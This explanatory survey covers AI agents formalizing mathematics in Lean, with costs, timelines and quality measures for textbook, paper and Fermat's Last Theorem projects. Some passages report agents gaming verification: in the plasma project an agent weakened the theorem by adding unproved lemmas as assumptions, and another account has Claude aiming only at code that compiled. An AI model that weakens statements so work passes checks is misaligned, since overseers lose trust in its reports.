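Rammal and colleagues report their computing use as 183 billion tokens, weighted by price, rather than in dollars. At $5 per million input tokens, the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, this comes to about $916,000. The sources have about 4,090 pages, so the average is roughly $224 per page, or $321 per completed target.

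This average hides very large differences:

| Source | Pages | Targets completed | Estimated cost | Cost per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional analysis | 176 | 68 of 72 | $2,800 | $16 |
| Real analysis | 92 | 175 of 177 | $2,900 | $32 |
| Algebraic combinatorics | 49 | 37 of 39 | $7,200 | $147 |
| Number theory | 318 | 460 of 576 | $77,000 | $243 |
| Representations of Lie groups | 161 | 74 of 185 | $227,000 | $1,409 |

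Formalizing a page on Lie groups cost 90 times as much as formalizing a page of functional analysis, and the system still completed fewer than half of the targets. The difference in cost probably depends mainly on how much of the necessary theory Mathlib already has. The two cheapest formalizations have little more than 2,000 lines each, while the one on Lie groups has more than 50,000. A single price per page is therefore useful only for books whose prerequisites Mathlib covers to a similar extent.

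Richard Stanley's algebraic combinatorics notes are the closest match to the book in Meta's first run. They cost about $195 per completed target, about a third less than the roughly $300 in that run. Gloeckle and colleagues had predicted a larger, threefold saving, but one short set of notes is weak evidence against their prediction. Mathematicians with Lean experience who reviewed the formalization found most of it solid, but its two hardest results depended on unproved axioms.

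The researchers used the same notes to test which parts of the system mattered. With equal computing budgets, the full system completed 77 per cent of the targets. It completed 64 per cent without the orchestrator's continued planning, 57 per cent without the guides, and 51 per cent without checks on the finished targets. Having several workers compete on the same task also saved time. After four hours, runs with three or five workers per task had completed 62 to 68 per cent of the targets, compared with 44 per cent for a run with one.

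The runs compare as follows:

| Run | Pages | Time | Model cost | Cost per page | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloeckle and colleagues | More than 500 | 1 week | About $100,000 | About $200 | Changed prompts and roles, restarted the system, checked a sample of statements |
| Wang and colleagues | 479 | About 3 weeks | Counted in Lean checks, not dollars | Unknown | Reviewed theorem statements |
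| Urban | 241, unfinished | 2 weeks for most of the first 160,000 lines | $100 paid, about $4,400 at list prices | Unfinished | Wrote instructions, sometimes chose the next theorem |
| Bryant and colleagues | 241 | 24 active days | $160 paid, $8,895 at list prices, for the second phase | At least $37 at list prices | Sent 129 messages in the second phase |
| Brown and colleagues | About 200, unfinished | Under 3 days | About $150 paid | Unfinished | Set the rules, resolved conflicts, corrected balances |
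| Rammal and colleagues | About 4,090, with 71 per cent of targets completed | About 1 week per book | About $916,000 at list prices | About $224 | From nothing to a few messages a day |

### Research papers and the results they cite

A research paper is shorter than a textbook but usually depends on more outside work. One cited theorem may depend on several older papers, each with citations of its own, and Mathlib may contain none of their results. To avoid formalizing all this earlier work, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues have their system, Theo, declare cited results as axioms and prove only what the paper itself proves. Similarly, referees rarely recheck the proofs of cited theorems.

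Theo first writes any definitions that Mathlib lacks. It tests each new definition by trying to prove several well-known facts about it. If the proofs fail, the definition may be wrong or awkward to use. Theo then breaks the paper's argument into lemmas. It proves each theorem from its lemmas before proving the lemmas themselves, to avoid spending time on lemmas that turn out to be useless.

The researchers tried it on seven papers. Five came from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two were proofs that OpenAI published in 2026.

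| Main result formalized | Axioms added | Cost at list prices |
|---|---|---|
| Solving many copies of a communication problem together can be cheaper than solving them separately (2025) | 0 | $1,697 |
| Placing a facility at the median of people's locations is never far from optimal (2025) | 0 | $1,240 |
| A sharp form of Talagrand's selector process conjecture (2025) | 1 | $688 |
| A limit on recovering a list of probabilities from damaged samples (2025) | 2 | $2,609 |
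| Six averages determine a mixture of two bell curves (2010) | 3 | $4,527 |
| Some sets of points have more unit distances than Erdős conjectured (2026) | 2 | $2,481 |
| The cycle double cover conjecture in graph theory (2026) | 3 | $438 |

The total cost was $13,681 at list prices, though the researchers paid about $1,200 in subscriptions over six months. Papers with more axioms were not consistently cheaper. The most expensive paper has three axioms, and the two with no axioms cost less than average. To measure how much the axioms save, someone would have to formalize the same paper twice, once assuming its cited results and once proving them.

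The price per page is also not obviously lower than for a textbook. Formalizing four of the STOC papers, which total 40 pages in the conference proceedings, cost $9,065, or about $227 a page. The axioms save money because the agents don't have to formalize the earlier work those pages rely on. For the unit-distance proof, they left out two results in algebraic number theory from the 1960s.

The cycle double cover run took 46 hours and the unit-distance run 220 hours, or about nine days. Both were shorter than the 12 to 23 days Bernstein had needed for each of his papers, but the papers differ too much to give a reliable estimate of the speedup. People mainly wrote prompts and checked statements. In one prompt, the researcher told the system to follow the paper's proofs exactly and keep working for 20 hours until the researcher came back.

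### What the axioms leave unproved

A theorem that depends on an axiom is only as reliable as the axiom. The cited result may be wrong, or the formal version may claim more than the original. Theo therefore has agents compare each axiom with the cited result. A theorem proved in another formalization can later replace an axiom if the two projects state the result in compatible ways.

The formalizations also cover only some of the papers' main theorems. For example, Theo did not formalize the main contribution of the paper on bell curves, a fast algorithm for learning the mixture. The paper on facility location infers one property of its formula from a graph without proving it, so the researchers left that property out of the formal theorem.

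The single axiom for Huy Tuan Pham's paper on Talagrand's conjecture is different because it is a step that the paper claims to prove. The proof depends on a lemma about collections of sets, and Theo found a small counterexample to the lemma. It uses the numbers from 0 to 12 and the collection that contains {0, 1, 2} and the ten one-element sets {3} to {12}.

A cover of a collection is a list of sets such that every set in the collection contains at least one set on the list. Each listed set with k elements has weight p^k. The lemma matters for the collections in the theorem, which are those where every cover has a total weight above 1/2. With p = 1/16, listing the ten one-element sets gives a weight of 10 × 1/16 = 0.625, and covering {0, 1, 2} adds almost nothing. The only other way to cover the one-element sets is to list the empty set, which has weight 1. The example therefore meets the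 theorem's conditions, but the lemma fails for it. A separate computer enumeration and a human expert confirmed the gap.

The researchers insisted on following the published argument, which helped expose the problem, since a prover free to choose its own route might have avoided the faulty lemma. Theo could not find another proof of the step, so it kept the step as an axiom and proved everything else. Soltani Moakhar and colleagues do not claim that Pham's theorem is false. A correct proof of the missing step could replace the axiom without changes to the rest of the formalization.

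## Fermat's Last Theorem and other million-line formalizations

The textbook runs cost the most where Mathlib lacked the theory a book needed. Proving Fermat's Last Theorem requires a great deal of such theory, although its statement is simple: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after repairing a gap with the help of his former student Richard Taylor.

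In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The formalization has 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the length of Mathlib. According to Anthropic, the agents used an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and produced about six billion tokens of output. The theorem was the last one left on Wiedijk's list of 100 formalization challenges, which had been a benchmark for 20 years.

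### The argument that Claude formalized

The original papers by Wiles and Taylor fill about 150 pages, but they rely on a large body of earlier work. Buzzard (2026), in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, puts a full proof at 2,000 to 3,000 pages. In outline, for a prime exponent p:

1. A solution aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ would define a particular curve, the Frey curve: y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ).
2. Certain points on this curve give a "Galois representation", which describes symmetries among numbers by 2 × 2 matrices. A theorem of Barry Mazur implies that this representation does not break into smaller pieces.
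3. Wiles's argument shows that the curve comes from a modular form. It starts from another deep result, the Langlands–Tunnell theorem.
4. Kenneth Ribet's theorem then shows that the representation also comes from a modular form of a much more restricted kind. No such form exists, so there is no solution.

Claude followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Taylor's 1995 exposition of this argument and proved the deep theorems only in the cases the argument needs.

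### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic's earlier attempts began well, but the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab, a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform used in the successful run, says the agents also duplicated one another's work. Excluding generated boilerplate, about 7 per cent of the final proof, or some 700,000 lines, came from the earlier attempts. The 11 days do not include the time spent on these attempts.

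The successful run used the Prove2Me platform (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *Prove2Me*). The platform avoids the merge queue that had slowed Meta's textbook run, where a change to one lemma forced Lean to recompile everything that depended on it.

Prove2Me stores each theorem statement separately from its proofs. Nobody can edit a statement once it is submitted, but anyone can submit a proof or disproof of it, or submit a corrected version as a new statement. A proof may use other, unproved statements on the platform. Chen and colleagues call such a proof a proof-sketch, and illustrate it with the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019.

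An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners. Huang's theorem states that if someone selects more than half of them, at least one selected corner has √n or more selected neighbours. The sketch relies mainly on three lemmas about matrices and their eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches certain directions:

- A matrix whose nonzero entries, 1 and −1, mark the neighbouring corners has only two eigenvalues, √n and −√n. Each occurs 2ⁿ⁻¹ times.
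- If someone deletes k rows and the matching columns, the largest remaining eigenvalue is at least as large as the original matrix's eigenvalue number k + 1, counting down from the largest.
- The largest eigenvalue is never greater than the largest number of neighbours that any corner has.

Selecting 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners means deleting 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 rows and columns. The largest remaining eigenvalue is therefore at least the 2ⁿ⁻¹-th largest eigenvalue of the original matrix, which is √n. It follows that some selected corner has at least √n selected neighbours. Lean can check this reasoning before any of the three lemmas is proved. Other agents can then prove the lemmas in any order without downloading or compiling the main theorem. When all three are proved, the platform marks the main theorem as proved.

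Together, the sketches form a graph of which statements depend on which, and agents used it to decide what to work on next. Each statement also has a description in ordinary language, so an agent can search for an existing result before writing a new one.

The evidence does not establish that the platform was the only difference between failure and success, although The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* concludes that it was. Anthropic does not say whether the failed attempts used the same model, and the successful run also had a new harness, the software that launches and coordinates the agents. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about their own results, since newer models and the platform arrived together. Separating the two effects would require running the same model with and without the platform.

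### Smaller projects on the same platform

Between mid-June and the end of July 2026, before the Fermat run, outside contributors finished several projects on Prove2Me with ordinary subscriptions:

| Source | Lines of Lean | Agents | Days | Subscription cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper on filling in a matrix from a few known entries | 81,000 | 9 | 16 | $600 |
| Sipser–Gács–Lautemann theorem in complexity theory | 55,000 | 3 | 8 | $400 |
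| Textbook on bandit algorithms | 151,000 | 6 | 13 | $400 |
| Textbook on linear optimization | 17,000 | 4 | 7 | $200 |

The formalization of the bandit textbook cost $400 and is longer than Meta's formalization of a combinatorics textbook, which cost about $100,000. Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two costs, because the $400 is what they paid in flat monthly fees. In the Isabelle topology project, the same usage cost about 55 times as much at list prices as by subscription. At that ratio, the $400 would be about $22,000, still well below Meta's cost, though the books also differ in difficulty.

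Anthropic researchers later formalized Vinogradov's theorem in three days using three personal subscriptions. The theorem is that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The agents' estimates and the actual times

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* is a log of the run with excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The agents had proved about 2,100 theorems by the second day and more than 10,000 by the sixth. The log also records how long they expected some parts to take:

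| Part of the proof | Agents' estimate | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of the argument for Mazur's theorem | 1–3 weeks, on the morning of day 5 | Finished at about 9:40 that evening |
| A step in the Langlands–Tunnell theorem | "Weeks" | Finished in 2 hours 16 minutes |
| Ribet's theorem | "Months", as of day 4 | Finished on day 11 |

The Langlands–Tunnell step went quickly mostly because an agent found that one of its earlier proofs already contained the hard part. The agent then wrote a 7,300-line proof, which the platform accepted on the first try.

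These estimates are not a human baseline, because nobody asked number theorists how long the same steps would take them. The agents' forecasts were also unreliable, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. On day 4, for example, one agent rated a lemma as a few days' work, and another then noticed that the lemma as stated depended on Ribet's theorem. Claude also chose most of the excerpts, which concentrate on important moments, so they may include a larger share of pleasant surprises than the run as a whole.

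According to the log, the agents spent some of their time checking and correcting statements as well as proving them. Before an agent worked on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true, and they caught several false ones this way. On day 9, an agent found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., and by 12:54 p.m. the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch that depended on it. On the last morning, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma because it had argued one case instead of calculating it. A second agent did the calculation and found a counterexample before any agent had tried to write a proof.

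The last open statement was proved at 10 pm on 17 August. Prove2Me had checked each proof separately but not all of them together, so one agent told the team to describe the theorem as "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check". The team recompiled every proof the next morning and built everything as one Lean project on 19 August, for a total of 13 days.

### What people contributed

The only Lean or mathematics that people wrote was the one-line statement of the goal theorem. During the run they occasionally encouraged the agents or commented on priorities, as in "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority." A human reviewer remarked on which of Mazur's arguments the agents had used, but the agents had already finished that part.

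This was far less supervision than Gauss had needed for the prime number theorem. But the human effort also included building the platform and harness, running the failed attempts and rechecking the result. Anthropic doesn't report how many hours any of this took, so nobody can calculate a speedup in human hours.

Claude also started from a great deal of existing human work:

- Mathlib provided the basic algebra, analysis and number theory.
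- The opening reduction follows the blueprint of Buzzard's project at Imperial College London.
- Claude adapted 106 files from Buzzard's project and from flt-regular, an earlier formalization of the theorem for a special class of exponents called regular primes.
- The exposition by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor had already organized the argument.

The 106 files are a tiny share of the 60,474 in the finished project, but some of them were essential. Claude's main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. The smaller odd primes are all regular, and flt-regular already contained a proof of the theorem for regular primes.

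### How Claude got past the missing definitions

In April 2026, Buzzard could not see a way to formalize the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 2029. He thought the main obstacle was definitions. Companies had chosen projects such as sphere packing, in which every definition was either already in Mathlib or easy to write. Fermat's Last Theorem needs much harder definitions, and he had seen AI struggle with them. When he asked an AI system to define Hilbert modular forms, its third attempt was nearly right, but by then he thought writing the definition himself would have been easier.

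He challenged AI developers to formalize Mazur's theorem, whose proof is a 150-page paper from 1977. Four months later, Claude proved the case needed for Fermat's Last Theorem on the fifth day of its run.

Better models and the new platform probably both helped, but Claude's task was also easier than writing definitions for a library. It could use narrow versions of difficult concepts, such as a definition of modularity that applies only to a particular equation for a curve. Definitions in Mathlib have to be general enough to suit many later theorems. The narrow definitions cannot weaken the final theorem, because its statement involves only whole numbers and their powers. If a definition had been wrong in a way that mattered, later steps of the proof would have failed.

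### Why five years divided by 11 days is not a speedup

Buzzard has a £1 million grant to work on Fermat's Last Theorem from October 2024 to September 2029. Those five years are about 166 times as long as Claude's 11 days, but the two projects had different aims. Buzzard proposed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s and to assume those, so Claude proved considerably more than the grant required. Buzzard is also formalizing a more modern proof, and the five years are the planned length of a project that is still under way.

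The grant also pays for work that Claude did not attempt, so comparing dates makes Buzzard's project look slower than it was. He and his collaborators spent most of 2025 defining a space of automorphic forms, which are relatives of modular forms, and proving that it is finite-dimensional. Mathematicians had known this since the 1960s, so he could have assumed it, but he formalized it because he wanted the main concepts in Mathlib.

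Buzzard compiled Claude's code and confirmed that it checks. In *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog Xena, he congratulated Anthropic and called the idea that he had no work left "a naive reaction". He still has to add fundamental objects from modern number theory to Mathlib, and he has promised an interactive document for exploring the modern proof. He considers the document perhaps the most important part and does not expect Anthropic to write it. He thinks mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from the formalization, since number theorists already trusted the proof, but he is excited by what it shows about autoformalization. He expects AI to formalize new research as it appears and to expose gaps in the existing literature.

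A rough estimate of the speedup has to be based on the mathematics rather than the grant. At Avigad and Harrison's rate of half a page to a page a day, 2,000 to 3,000 pages would take one expert 2,000 to 6,000 long working days, or 8 to 24 years. Ten experts would need between ten months and two and a half years, which is about 25 to 80 times as long as Claude's run. This probably overstates the speedup, because Claude proved only special cases and so did not have to formalize every page. Using Hales's slower rate of a page a week would make the estimate several times larger. The experts would probably have produced better code. Claude wrote in its own comparison with the Imperial College project that its proof is unreadable as mathematics and would fail most of Mathlib's entry rules.

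The cost is also uncertain. The Next Web calculates that six billion output tokens would cost $300,000 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.1, but that excludes everything the agents read. In Meta's textbook run, reading cost about six times as much as writing, even with the discount for stored text. At the same ratio, the Fermat run would have cost about $2 million at list prices, more than Buzzard's entire £1 million grant. Buzzard also wondered whether Anthropic had spent more than his grant.

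### Seventeen hours for the Navier–Stokes proof

Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem followed a published proof, whereas OpenAI formalized a new solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The problem asks whether a smoothly moving fluid, as described by the standard equations, can develop a point where its speed becomes infinite. The AI-generated proof shows that it can. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented the written proof and its Lean formalization together on 8 September.

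According to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 agents found the Navier–Stokes proof after 88 hours, and formalizing and verifying it took another 17 hours. Formalization and verification therefore took about 16 per cent of the total time. A different AI model did that part, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The Navier–Stokes work used roughly 130 billion output tokens, more than 20 times as many as the Fermat run, although tokens from different models require different amounts of computing.

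The written proof has 166 pages. By Avigad and Harrison's rule, one expert would need 166 to 332 days to formalize a paper of that length, but that estimate can't be compared with the 17 hours. *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. The model may have formalized a different, easier proof.

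Soltani Moakhar and colleagues' system had taken 220 hours to formalize OpenAI's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture. It had to follow a published argument, however, so the difference in time does not show which system was faster.

### The 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts generated by an unreleased model. Most results took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Buzzard writes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) that about 45 per cent of the papers (about 325) came with Lean code.

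That share overstates how many of the main results OpenAI had formalized. Buzzard also counts 290 theorems with Lean code, but for about 38 of them (13 per cent), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main theorem.

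Buzzard's impression is that the company published before finishing some of the formalizations. If so, formalizing the mathematics took longer than finding it, at least for those papers. The three papers that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error had no Lean code.

### Sixteen and seventeen million lines

Two formalizations from November 2026 are longer than the Fermat proof. Aditya Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom Math's agents converted the Stacks Project, an online reference work on algebraic geometry, into about 16 million lines of Lean. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the zeta function and had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper.

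There seems to be no published figure for how long either one took to write, so only their size is available for comparison:

| Source text | Pages | Lines of Lean | Lines per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's combinatorics textbook | More than 500 | 130,000 | About 260 |
| Stacks Project | 7,654 | 16 million | About 2,100 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 2,000–3,000 | 13 million | 4,300–6,500 |
| Riemann hypothesis | No paper | 17 million | Not defined |

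The Fermat proof has at least 16 times as many lines per page as the textbook, partly because Prove2Me's agents prove statements separately and often repeat one another's supporting lemmas, even with a search tool. By Claude's count, about a fifth of the lines in the proof files are exact copies of declarations elsewhere in the project, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. About 2.5 million lines are generated boilerplate.

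However, the Fermat run used only about 460 output tokens for each line of the finished proof, compared with about 4,300 in Meta's run. The copied and generated lines explain some of this difference, but Meta's run also devoted much of its computing to agents whose work it never used.

### Why new proofs have no human baseline

A team of people could conceivably formalize the same published proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but the Riemann hypothesis had no earlier text for people to formalize. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the Italian mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a separate 900-page draft proof, written without AI. But his draft is in ordinary language, so the time he spent on it measures research rather than formalization.

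Research and formalization can also overlap. Anthropic reports that Claude formalized many of its recent results while still proving them, and that it seems to use partial formal proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. In that case Lean may shorten the research, even though writing the code takes time. Formalization time can be measured separately, as with OpenAI's 17 hours, only when a model formalizes a proof after finding it.

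Formalization can also determine when mathematicians announce a result. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), researchers now use Lean to establish that they have a theorem before they write a readable proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, held back one result because its Lean verification was not ready.

Proofs can also be compared by how long they took to confirm. Wiles presented his original argument in June 1993, and reviewers took about two months to find the gap, which he then spent a year repairing. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that Lean FRO ran the Riemann proof's code through Lean's checker and declared "full confidence" in it the day after Alpöge's announcement. Unlike Wiles's reviewers, however, people running a Lean check don't need to understand the argument. Two weeks after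 OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof, James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR, in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof.

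## Applied mathematics, economics and software

Claude could use narrow definitions in its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because the theorem's statement mentions only whole numbers. A theorem about a plasma, an auction or a file compressor has to define those things in its statement. If a definition is wrong, the theorem is about something else, and Lean can't detect the mistake. Mathlib also lacks many of these definitions, so each project has to write its own, which don't go through Mathlib's review.

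Agents have produced a lot of checked code in these fields since early 2026. Few of the projects recorded how long people worked, and in the largest one, people had reviewed almost none of the formal statements.

### A textbook on numerical methods

Computers usually solve differential equations approximately, by moving a system forward in small steps. John Butcher's textbook on the subject examines how accurate and stable the different methods are, and Mathlib covers almost none of it. Meek, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Numerical Analysis*, had agents formalize the book in Lean. Their system repeated this cycle:

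1. A planner read the state of the project and wrote instructions.
2. A worker stated each theorem in full, with `sorry` for the proof, and then tried to replace the sorries one at a time.
3. An evaluator read the changes and scored the progress from −2 to 2.
4. If four scores in a row were zero or lower, a consultant gave the planner advice.

The agents kept no memory between cycles and communicated through files. The software blocked changes that did not compile and limited any increase in the number of sorries.

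The agents fully proved 84 of the book's 175 statements (48 per cent) and stated another 12 without finishing the proofs. They covered more than 74 per cent of the statements in four of the five chapters, but only 35 per cent in the longest, which is on Runge–Kutta methods, a large family of step-by-step methods. The planner and worker ran Claude Opus 4.6, and newer models would probably get further. Meek and colleagues give no elapsed time or cost for these results, so the study is evidence about quality rather than speed.

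They measured quality in three ways:

- **Semantic correctness:** whether the formal statement implies the textbook statement, and the reverse.
- **Mathlib reuse:** whether the agents had reproved results that follow directly from a single Mathlib theorem.
- **Cross-file reuse:** whether a Lean proof refers to an earlier result when the textbook depends on that result.

They applied these measures to earlier textbook runs as well, including the one by Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta, which had cost about $200 a page:

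| Measure | Numerical methods | M2F's analysis texts | Meta's combinatorics textbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that differ from the source | 42% | 25% | 18% |
| Proofs that one Mathlib theorem could replace | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Textbook dependencies that appear in the Lean proof | 48% | Not measured | 45% |

The M2F figure of 25 per cent is hard to compare with the others because all but 30 of its 1,864 statements were checked against M2F's own description of the theorem instead of the original text.

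A language model judged whether the statements matched. Two of the researchers checked 20 of its verdicts on the numerical textbook and agreed with all ten favourable ones and eight of the ten unfavourable ones. If the judge was wrong equally often elsewhere, about 34 per cent of the statements differ, rather than the 42 per cent it reported. In one disputed case, the book calls a matrix stable if some constant limits the size of all its powers. The Lean definition takes the constant as an input, which is normal in Mathlib, but the judge wrongly counted it as an extra assumption.

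The genuine faults fell into three groups:

- **Missing parts.** One definition in the book introduces three related quantities, and the Lean version defines only one.
- **Extra assumptions.** The Lean version of one theorem requires a limit on the size of a matrix, which the book does not.
- **Special cases.** A theorem about n × n matrices of every size became seven theorems, for n = 1 to n = 7.

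All this code compiled and added no axioms, and the proofs counted as complete contained no sorries. The judge rated a formal version as equivalent or stronger for only 55 of the book's 175 statements (31 per cent), and some of those may still lack a complete proof.

The low rate of cross-file reuse was less serious, because for 24 of the 30 missing references the researchers examined, the proof had used a Mathlib result instead.

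Meek and colleagues think Mathlib's thin coverage plausibly explains why their formalization had more mismatches than Meta's. But the two runs also used different agents and instructions, so testing this would require running one system on both books.

Other groups working on numerical mathematics had to guard against similar faults. *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) reports that Claude worked only toward code that compiled until the researchers gave it explicit rules about acceptable statements. They instructed it to prefer an honest `sorry` to a dishonest theorem. They also did not send whole proofs directly to Aristotle, partly because it took too long on large numerical proofs.

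Formalizing more general theorems in this field is feasible. *Fyan* (2026) describes a 9,355-line library of 20 linked units on numerical methods for differential equations. One unit proves error bounds for a family of methods rather than just a few of its members. All 20 units were complete in their original version of Lean, but three needed repairs to work with a newer version of Lean and Mathlib.

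### A probability textbook and its author

Mathlib covers much more of probability theory, but often in a form that students would not recognize. *From Lecture Notes to Lean* (Shum, 2026) describes an effort to formalize Shum's own undergraduate textbook, which has 81 definitions and 127 theorems in 14 chapters. The work was still under way in July 2026, and he had not finished formalizing the 107 examples and 134 problems.

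An AI agent drafts the formal statements and proofs, and Lean checks the proofs. A separate review compares each statement, and any supporting lemmas that affect its meaning, with the passage in the book. Shum checks the meaning himself and decides whether a suspected error in the book is real. If the passage, the Lean statement or an important lemma changes later, someone has to repeat the review.

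Much of the work consists of "bridges", lemmas that connect the book's version of a result to Mathlib's. For example, under the strong law of large numbers, the average of many independent measurements approaches the expected value. The book's version assumes that the measurements are mutually independent, while Mathlib's requires only that every pair is independent. The bridge proves that the book's assumption implies Mathlib's, so the book's version follows from the existing theorem.

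One early definition of variance compiled but was too permissive. Variance measures how far values spread around their mean, and the book requires the mean to be finite. Lean functions must return a value for every input, so Mathlib assigns 0 to any integral that does not exist. Suppose a random number equals 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the mean, which is therefore infinite, but Lean's integral would give a mean and variance of 0. The corrected version requires proof that the mean and variance exist before anyone can use them.

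The agent also found an error in the book. According to a theorem about a type of integral, a function that is integrable from a to c and from c to b is also integrable from a to b. The agent produced a counterexample. The book has a general assumption that rules out such cases, but the theorem did not include it.

Shum describes which decisions he still had to make himself, but he does not report hours or costs, or how much faster the agent made the rest of the work.

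### Nearly a million lines of economics

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) is much larger and had far less human checking. It is meant to let researchers formalize papers on auctions, matching markets, voting and online ratings without learning Lean. By July 2026, AI agents had formalized 20 papers fully and four partly. Garg co-wrote 14 of the 20, and the other six include David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching.

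The published total of 986,391 lines of Lean is exactly the sum of the line counts for the 24 papers, so it seems to exclude the shared library's 146,000 lines. Just over half of the shared library is about probability, which many of the papers need and which is harder to formalize in Lean than discrete mathematics. Two papers, one on test-optional college admissions and one on surge pricing for drivers, each took more than 120,000 lines. Much of that code defines what it means for a strategy to be optimal except in cases with probability zero.

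Garg's agents had used 22.8 billion tokens by 5 June, when 13 papers were finished and about five more were in progress. At list prices this would have cost $16,416, or roughly $900 to $1,300 per paper, depending on how one counts the unfinished ones. Garg often used a faster mode that costs about twice as much, so the true cost is probably higher. On a $200 monthly subscription, a paper took about a week's allowance, or $50.

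Garg wrote no Lean himself, but he sent more than 2,000 prompts in about six weeks. Many only told the agent to keep going. Others corrected misunderstandings that a mathematician would spot quickly. While formalizing the surge-pricing paper, for instance, the agent wrote long proofs to avoid dividing by zero because it had not noticed that the paper's assumptions already ruled this out. Garg turned repeated corrections into standing instructions, and the agents later worked overnight or all day without help. He does not say how many hours he spent.

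The project is furthest behind on checking the formal statements. Garg built a dashboard that shows each statement beside the original, so that a person can approve it without reading the proof. His table lists 865 items to review across the 24 papers, of which people had reviewed ten. He writes that the AI and Lean parts of the work are complete but the expensive human part is not.

In the meantime, AI agents compare the statements with the papers, but they may miss the same errors as the agents that wrote the code. An author without much Lean experience may not check them any better, though. For example, one paper uses Thompson sampling, a method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. Garg includes the six-line Lean definition of the method and says that even he finds it hard to tell whether it is right. Approving a statement also means trusting the definitions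 it uses. One theorem about a function being convex, meaning that its graph curves upward, relies on a definition of "convex" that the agents wrote for the shared library.

The agents found minor errors in the published papers, including a bound that appears to be missing a factor of 2. The corrected bound was still strong enough for the paper's main result, and Garg reports no fatal errors so far. People still have to check the statements, which is the most important human step, and the price of $900 to $1,300 does not include it.

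A separate project, also named EconCSLib, takes the opposite approach. Garg explains that Xiaohui Bei and colleagues have a Lean expert write the main definitions and statements, with AI helping on the proofs. This is slower and requires rarer skills, but other projects can rely on the definitions with more confidence.

### Fifty hours on a plasma theorem

The best record of human time in these fields comes from *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (Ilin, 2026), which formalizes a theorem about plasma, a gas of charged particles. Under the theorem's assumptions, a plasma that has stopped changing has the same density and temperature everywhere, no electric field and a constant magnetic field.

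Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the proof in a five-turn conversation, and Ilin checked it by hand. Claude Code then wrote all the Lean, and Aristotle proved many of the lemmas. Mathlib lacked the definitions needed to state the theorem, so the agents had to define the effect of particle collisions and a form of calculus for a periodic box, in which a particle that leaves on one side returns on the other. Such groundwork makes up about half of the 10,445 lines.

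Ilin estimates that he spent about 50 hours supervising the ten-day project. He paid $200 for a subscription, and the same usage would have cost about $6,300 at list prices.

Nobody has formalized the theorem by hand, so the speedup is unknown. Ilin's project took ten days, which is not dramatically shorter than the 12 to 23 days that Bernstein's solo projects took without AI, but Ilin's agents also had to build new foundations, and he wrote no code.

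Ilin spent some of his time stopping the agent from weakening the theorem. When it could not prove a difficult lemma, it often added the lemma to the theorem's assumptions. The code still compiled, and the number of sorries stayed low. By the fourth day the theorem had 42 assumptions, most of which the agent should have proved. Ilin eventually reduced them to 12. He also had Claude review the work as a hostile referee.

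Aristotle sped up the proofs and caught false lemmas. It proved 111 of 220 submissions, typically within nine minutes, and disproved 28. It returned another 66 unfinished after a median of 5.6 hours.

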